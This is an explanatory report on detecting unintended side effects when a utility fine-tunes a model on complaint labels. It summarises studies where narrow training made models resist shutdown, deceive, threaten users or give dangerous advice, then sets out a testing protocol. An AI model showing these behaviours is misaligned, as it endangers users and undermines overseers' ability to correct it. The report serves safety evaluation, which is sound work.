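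The difference between 26.9% after harmful training and 1.0% after the same amount of harmless training also rules out a simple version of this explanation, in which training erodes the model's safety at the same rate whatever the data contain. Erosion could still account for a small part of the effect, and it is the most natural explanation for the mild misalignment after training on upvoted chemistry answers.

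### What this means for 240 complaints

The explanations make different predictions for correctly labelled, harmless complaints:

| Explanation | Expected side effect | Closest experimental result |
|---|---|---|
| Training selects a character | None that is harmful, since sensible labels suggest a sensible author | 1.0% misaligned answers after harmless data from four domains |
| Generalization by similarity | Changes mainly on messages from customers and other sorting tasks | More harmful answers to prompts near the training data |
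| Loss of safety training | Slightly more harmful answers everywhere, increasing with the amount of training | Some misalignment after upvoted chemistry answers |

None of these experiments trained a language model only to output class labels, so they apply only indirectly to the utility. Together, they make it unlikely that training on 240 correct labels would change the model's behaviour dramatically. A more ordinary side effect is plausible on messages that resemble the training data. For example, the model might answer "routine" when a customer asks for help, because it has learned to classify every customer message.

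The utility could distinguish between the explanations by training three copies of the model for the same number of steps. The first is trained on the correct labels, the second on reversed labels, with gas leaks marked "routine" and billing queries "urgent", and the third is the copy trained on a neutral question. If training selects a character, only the reversed labels should make the model careless about other dangers, such as a question about mixing cleaning products. If training itself causes the damage, all three copies should get worse by about the same amount. If the effect depends on similarity to the training data, the reversed copy should be careless mainly about messages that read like complaints, and much less about a question in another format.

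## Checking for side effects before and after training

The utility can look for side effects in the 240 training texts before training and in the model afterwards. Reading the texts takes the least effort, and the utility can later test the model for any side effect the reader suspects. But people are not very good at guessing side effects from the data, and current AI models are only partly better.

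### How well people predict side effects

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues tested this on researchers. Only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects were known, so the team, from the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, first built a large collection. They used programs to generate and select datasets that read like ordinary training data but made a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, more likely to show one of eight behaviours, including threatening the user, resisting shutdown, collapsing into apologies under criticism and writing as if in the 19th century. The programs produced 9,119 candidates, of which 6,575 made the intended behaviour more common than in the original model, as judged by a stronger model. Each dataset had about 150 prompts and responses, fewer than the utility's 240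 complaints.

One dataset opens with friendly answers about leftover chicken, taco seasoning and why people "carry the one" in addition. A model trained on it told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine with dinner that they could definitely drive home.

Ye and colleagues then trained five other Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on every dataset. For 72% of the datasets, the intended behaviour increased in all five models. Most of these side effects therefore depend more on the data than on one model's quirks, so someone reading the data has some chance of predicting them. The behaviours that were hardest to predict transferred less often. Of the datasets whose behaviour three AI models had all failed to guess, 53% affected all five trained models, compared with 84% of those whose behaviour all three had guessed.

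In the human study, machine-learning researchers read datasets from a sample of 64 and predicted which of the eight behaviours each one would cause. They saw ten examples at first and could open the rest. Four of the 25 participants failed an attention check, and the other 21 made 168 predictions. Most datasets caused several behaviours, so Ye and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if it named any of them.

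| What counts as correct | Random guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended behaviour | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |
| Any behaviour the dataset caused | 50% | 63% | 86% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly better than the researchers, but the 86% overstates its skill. When it missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which was likely to be right because 43 of the 64 datasets happened to cause it. The first row doesn't have this problem.

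Both groups also had an easier task than the utility will, because they knew that every dataset had a side effect and could choose from a list. When Claude Opus 4.8 had to propose up to four possible side effects by itself, one of them fully matched the intended behaviour for only 19% of the collection, and partly matched it for another 37%.

Many of the effects are small. After training on one of the datasets that made it threaten users, the model showed any sign of this in only 3 of 96 test answers. Some effects also disappear on retraining. Ye and colleagues retrained the model on 540 datasets from a later version of the collection, which covers 18 behaviours and has a stricter rule for including datasets. Only 66% of the datasets met that rule again. Of those that did, 96% also caused at least one other behaviour, and the average was four. Finding one side effect is therefore a reason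 to look for others.

### Predicting whether there will be a side effect

The utility doesn't know whether training on its complaints will have any side effect. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) turned this harder problem into more than 5,000 forecasting questions. Each question names a model, a dataset and a type of failure, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and asks for the probability that training the model on the dataset will make the failure more common. An increase counts only if it is statistically significant and larger than the changes the same model shows after training on harmless data. Chen and colleagues measured each type of failure with 200 multiple-choice questions that each had one misaligned answer.

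Current AI models did poorly when simply prompted for a forecast, with AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol did well in the other study, but it had the easier task of choosing among eight behaviours when something was known to have happened.

Chen and colleagues did better by splitting up the forecast. One model reads 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a short report on anything in them that might corrupt a model. Another uses the report to score how coherently the data push towards each type of failure. A logistic regression then combines four numbers:

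- how often this type of failure increased after training on other datasets
- how strongly this dataset pushes towards it
- how strongly the dataset pushes towards any failure
- how often the model already failed in this way

On datasets and stronger models that the regression had not been trained on, this method reached an AUROC of 0.80. It relied almost entirely on the third number, so it seems to detect mainly whether a dataset is harmful in general. Its mean squared error was 0.134. About 22% of the test cases had a side effect, so always forecasting 22% would have given an error of 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.17. The method's forecasts are better than that, but they leave much of the outcome unpredicted.

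It is also unclear how useful the forecasts are for cleaning data. Chen and colleagues used them to remove suspicious examples from 1,000 ordinary chatbot conversations. This usually reduced misalignment on the multiple-choice questions. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, a misalignment score rose by 0.09 after training on the filtered data and by 0.13 after training on the unfiltered data, but the error bars overlapped.

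All of these datasets consist of full answers, so a forecast for 240 one-word labels would be a guess. The utility can still ask a strong model what the training texts might teach by accident, and use the answers as ideas for tests. It should still test even if that model finds nothing suspicious.

### Testing the model before and after

After training, the utility should give the original and trained models the same prompts on unrelated subjects, run a few tests of general ability that a program can mark, and have a person or an automated grader score the free-text answers.

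In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) set out standards for explaining changes between two versions of a model, some of which apply here. Researchers should give both versions the same prompts, decide beforehand how large a change must be to count, and use placebo controls to separate the effect of the particular data from the drift that any training causes.

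Ye and colleagues found that training on ordinary data alone could push some behaviours above the original model's normal range. "Resisting shutdown" was common, probably because the original model often gave stock refusals to questions about shutdown, and training on almost anything made it more willing to discuss them. For the later version of the collection, they therefore trained 40 models on random sets of 150 ordinary examples as placebo controls. A dataset had to raise the intended behaviour to more than three standard deviations above the average of those 40.

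The copy that the utility trained on a neutral question already serves as a placebo. One copy can't show how much results vary between harmless runs, so three or four copies with different random seeds would be better. Training each one on 240 texts takes little compute.

### Four explanations for a bad answer

If the trained model gives careless advice about mixing cleaning products, training on complaints may not be the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMERGE, a benchmark built to distinguish between the possible explanations. Its 3,202 test items cover eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice.

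| Explanation | How EMERGE checks for it | Example for the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Prior behaviour | Compares the trained model with the original on the same items | The original model gave the same careless advice |
| In-domain generalization | Leaves out items on the subject of the training data | The model calls a new kind of gas leak "routine" after training on wrong labels |
| Capability loss | Excludes incoherent answers and tests knowledge, maths and instruction following | The model no longer understands questions about chemicals |
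| Genuine emergence | Looks for an increase that remains after these checks | The model understands the question and now gives careless advice |

For 12 of its 13 training datasets, EMERGE also includes a harmless control with the same prompts but good answers. Training on the controls caused almost no increase in misalignment, so neither the prompts nor training in general can explain the effects.

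Domingues and colleagues express an increase as a share of how much worse the model could still have become. If *r*₀ is the rate of a behaviour before training and *r*₁ the rate afterwards,

Δ = (*r*₁ − *r*₀) / (1 − *r*₀).

This makes behaviours with different starting rates easier to compare, but it can make a change look larger than it is. The models' deception rates were already between 46% and 70% before training. Gemma 4 31B averaged a Δ of 0.425 for deception, which would be a rise of 17 percentage points for a model that started at 60%.

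Δ varied greatly across the eight models. Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, it was 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, with no clear relation to model size. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on the ability tests, so some of its apparent misalignment may be capability loss. Gemma 3 4B lost 5.9 points, but its Δ was only 0.217. LoRA left a large part of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture unchanged, which may explain its low Δ. A lack of side effects is therefore reassuring only if training clearly changed the behaviour it was meant to change.

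Most earlier studies summarised emergent misalignment as one rate, often measured on only eight questions. Domingues and colleagues found that this rate correlates with the overall size of the change (rank correlation 0.84) but is a poor guide to which behaviours changed. Models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions, although their Δ for discrimination was 0.18. Among pairs of trained models with exactly the same rate, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Each model was trained only once per dataset, so some of these differences might not recur in a second run.

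### False alarms and rare behaviours

Testing more behaviours also produces more false alarms. Suppose training has no side effects and the utility tests 40 behaviours at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%,

and on average there will be two. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Behaviours that tend to change together make a false alarm somewhat less likely, but several may then appear at once.

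The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each behaviour needs a p-value below 0.125%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it makes rare behaviours very hard to detect. Suppose the original model never shows a behaviour in 300 answers, and the trained model shows it *k* times. If the two models are equally likely to show it, the chance that all *k* cases come from the same model is 2 × 0.5ᵏ. Six cases are enough for the 5% level (3.1%), but the corrected level requires eleven. If the trained model's true rate is 2%, 300 answers will contain six or more cases a little over half the time and eleven or more only about 4% of the time.

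Testing twice is usually better. The utility can test all 40 behaviours at the 5% level, then retest only the flagged ones with new prompts and a newly trained model. An unaffected behaviour has a 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% chance of being flagged both times, so the chance of this happening to any of the 40 is about 10%. The second training run also shows whether an effect recurs. In the retraining experiment, a third of the effects did not.

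A test can find no bad answers even if the model sometimes gives them. If a share *p* of a model's answers are bad, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent answers is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 4.9%, so finding no bad answers in 300 is compatible with a rate near 1%. The upper 95% confidence limit on the rate after finding none is about 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes around 3,000 answers with no bad ones among them.

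The answers also have to come from different prompts. If the utility asks 30 questions ten times each and the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.5, the effective sample size is 300/5.5, or about 55. The upper limit is then roughly 5% instead of 1%.

### When the judge is wrong

Grading thousands of free-text answers by hand is slow, so researchers usually have another language model judge them. The judge's mistakes matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose it catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. If 3 of 300 answers are bad, it will flag about eight, and about six of those will be fine.

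If the judge makes the same mistakes with both models, its false alarms mostly cancel out in the comparison. With these error rates, a real increase of 5 percentage points shows up as 0.78 × 5 = 3.9 points. But training can change a model's style, which can change how often the judge errs. If the trained model's answers become very short and the judge wrongly flags 5% of them instead of 2%, that adds nine false alarms per 300 answers. The utility has to watch for this in particular because it trains its model to give one-word answers.

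Raw agreement between judges, like raw agreement between people, can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. In the study by Ye and colleagues, two judges gave the same label to 91% to 100% of the original model's answers for each behaviour, but most of those answers didn't show the behaviour. The correlation of 0.96 between the judges' average scores for the 9,119 candidate datasets is more convincing evidence that they agree.

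Comparisons can be much less reliable than that. Another judge chose which of two datasets looked more like real training data. When it was shown the same pair in both orders and had a clear preference each time, it changed its choice in 41.7% of cases. Combining 16 comparisons per dataset made the ratings fairly stable, with a reliability of 0.82 to 0.92 on a scale where 1 means no random error. But repetition doesn't remove a bias that affects every comparison, such as a preference for longer texts.

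Domingues and colleagues use two judges from different companies. They calculate the change from the original model separately for each judge and average the two changes, because one judge may score the same answers lower than the other. They normally count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100, and check whether other thresholds would change the models' ranking. Only one person checked the judges' scores against human judgement, so both judges could still be making the same mistakes.

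The utility's best check is to read the answers the judge flagged. It should also read a sample of the others to look for problems the judge missed. Neither the reader nor the judge should know which model wrote an answer.

### Looking inside the model

All these tests are limited to behaviours that someone thought of testing. With access to the model's weights, one can also look for changes without such a list. Minder and colleagues ran 10,000 random web texts through a model before and after narrow training. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's hidden state *h*₀ in the middle layer from the trained model's hidden state *h*₁, and averaged over all the texts:

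*d* = average of (*h*₁ − *h*₀).

*d* contained information about the training data, even though the web texts were unrelated to that data. The researchers used a tool called Patchscope to insert *d* into a simple prompt and list the model's most likely next words. They also added a multiple of *d* to the model's hidden states while it was writing. With this addition, a model trained on false facts about baking answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a method for baking cakes. A model that had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences wrote "cozy cat coffee".

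Minder and colleagues gave these activation results to an AI agent that could also send five prompts to each model. The agent identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 models. An agent without the activation results did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. On specific details, the first agent got high marks for 30% of the models and the second for 1%.

Minder and colleagues then asked whether the traces are an artefact of narrow training. If every training text is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking whatever it is reading. To test this, they replaced the component of the trained model's hidden states along *d* with the original model's values. Three models then got worse at predicting their training data, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary web text, which suggests that the trace is a form of overfitting. Broad chat training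 left few or no traces, so they warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic stand-ins for studying ordinary training.

Mixing in unrelated data removed most of the trace. Even adding 4,000 web pages to 40,000 synthetic documents weakened it considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agents could no longer reliably name the subject. The models also believed the implanted claims less, especially a small Llama model. Minder and colleagues say they can't be sure the mixing leaves no other problems.

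The utility will probably learn little from this check. It trains on a mixture of complaints and ordinary prompts, one prompt per complaint, which may hide the trace. Any remaining trace will most likely be about leaks and fuse boxes, which the utility already knows are in the training data. Words about anger would be more interesting, since they might mean that tone has become part of the rule. The model's behaviour may have changed even if the check finds no trace.

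### A minimum protocol for the complaints classifier

How much testing the utility needs depends on how it will use the model. If the model only sorts complaints, the software can accept only "urgent" and "routine" as answers and switch the LoRA weights off for every other task. Changes in the model's free-text answers then never reach a customer, and the utility can focus its testing on the labels. If the same model also writes to customers, the following tests are a reasonable minimum.

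1. Before training, have someone who didn't work on the dataset read all 240 texts and write down what else a model might learn from them. Ask a strong AI model the same question without giving it a list of options. Write test prompts for every plausible suggestion.
2. Choose about five main behaviours and decide how large a change would matter. Good candidates are answering a customer with a bare label, giving careless safety advice, refusing ordinary requests, being rude and inventing company policies. Testing each of the five at the 1% level keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 5%. Treat everything else as exploration that needs a second test.
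3. Write 300 different prompts, with 100 customer messages that need a real answer, 100 questions about dangers unrelated to the utility's work and 100 everyday requests. Add three short ability tests that a program can mark.
4. Run everything on the original model, the trained model and the copies trained on the neutral question, with identical settings. Do this once with an ordinary system prompt and once with the instructions used for sorting complaints, because some side effects appear only with a prompt from the training data.
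5. Have two judge models from different companies grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Read every answer that either judge flags, plus 100 that neither does.
6. Train the model again with a different random seed, and test every flagged behaviour on new prompts. If the behaviour increases again and the neutral copies don't show it, treat it as a side effect of the complaint labels. If the neutral copies show it too, the training settings are the more likely cause.
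7. If there is a side effect, try the copy saved after an earlier pass, then more ordinary data, and repeat the tests on new prompts. If neither helps, the prompt baseline may be the better classifier even if it sorts a few more complaints wrongly.
8. Report the number of answers along with the result. "No careless advice in 300 answers, so the rate is probably below 1%" tells a reader much more than "no side effects found".
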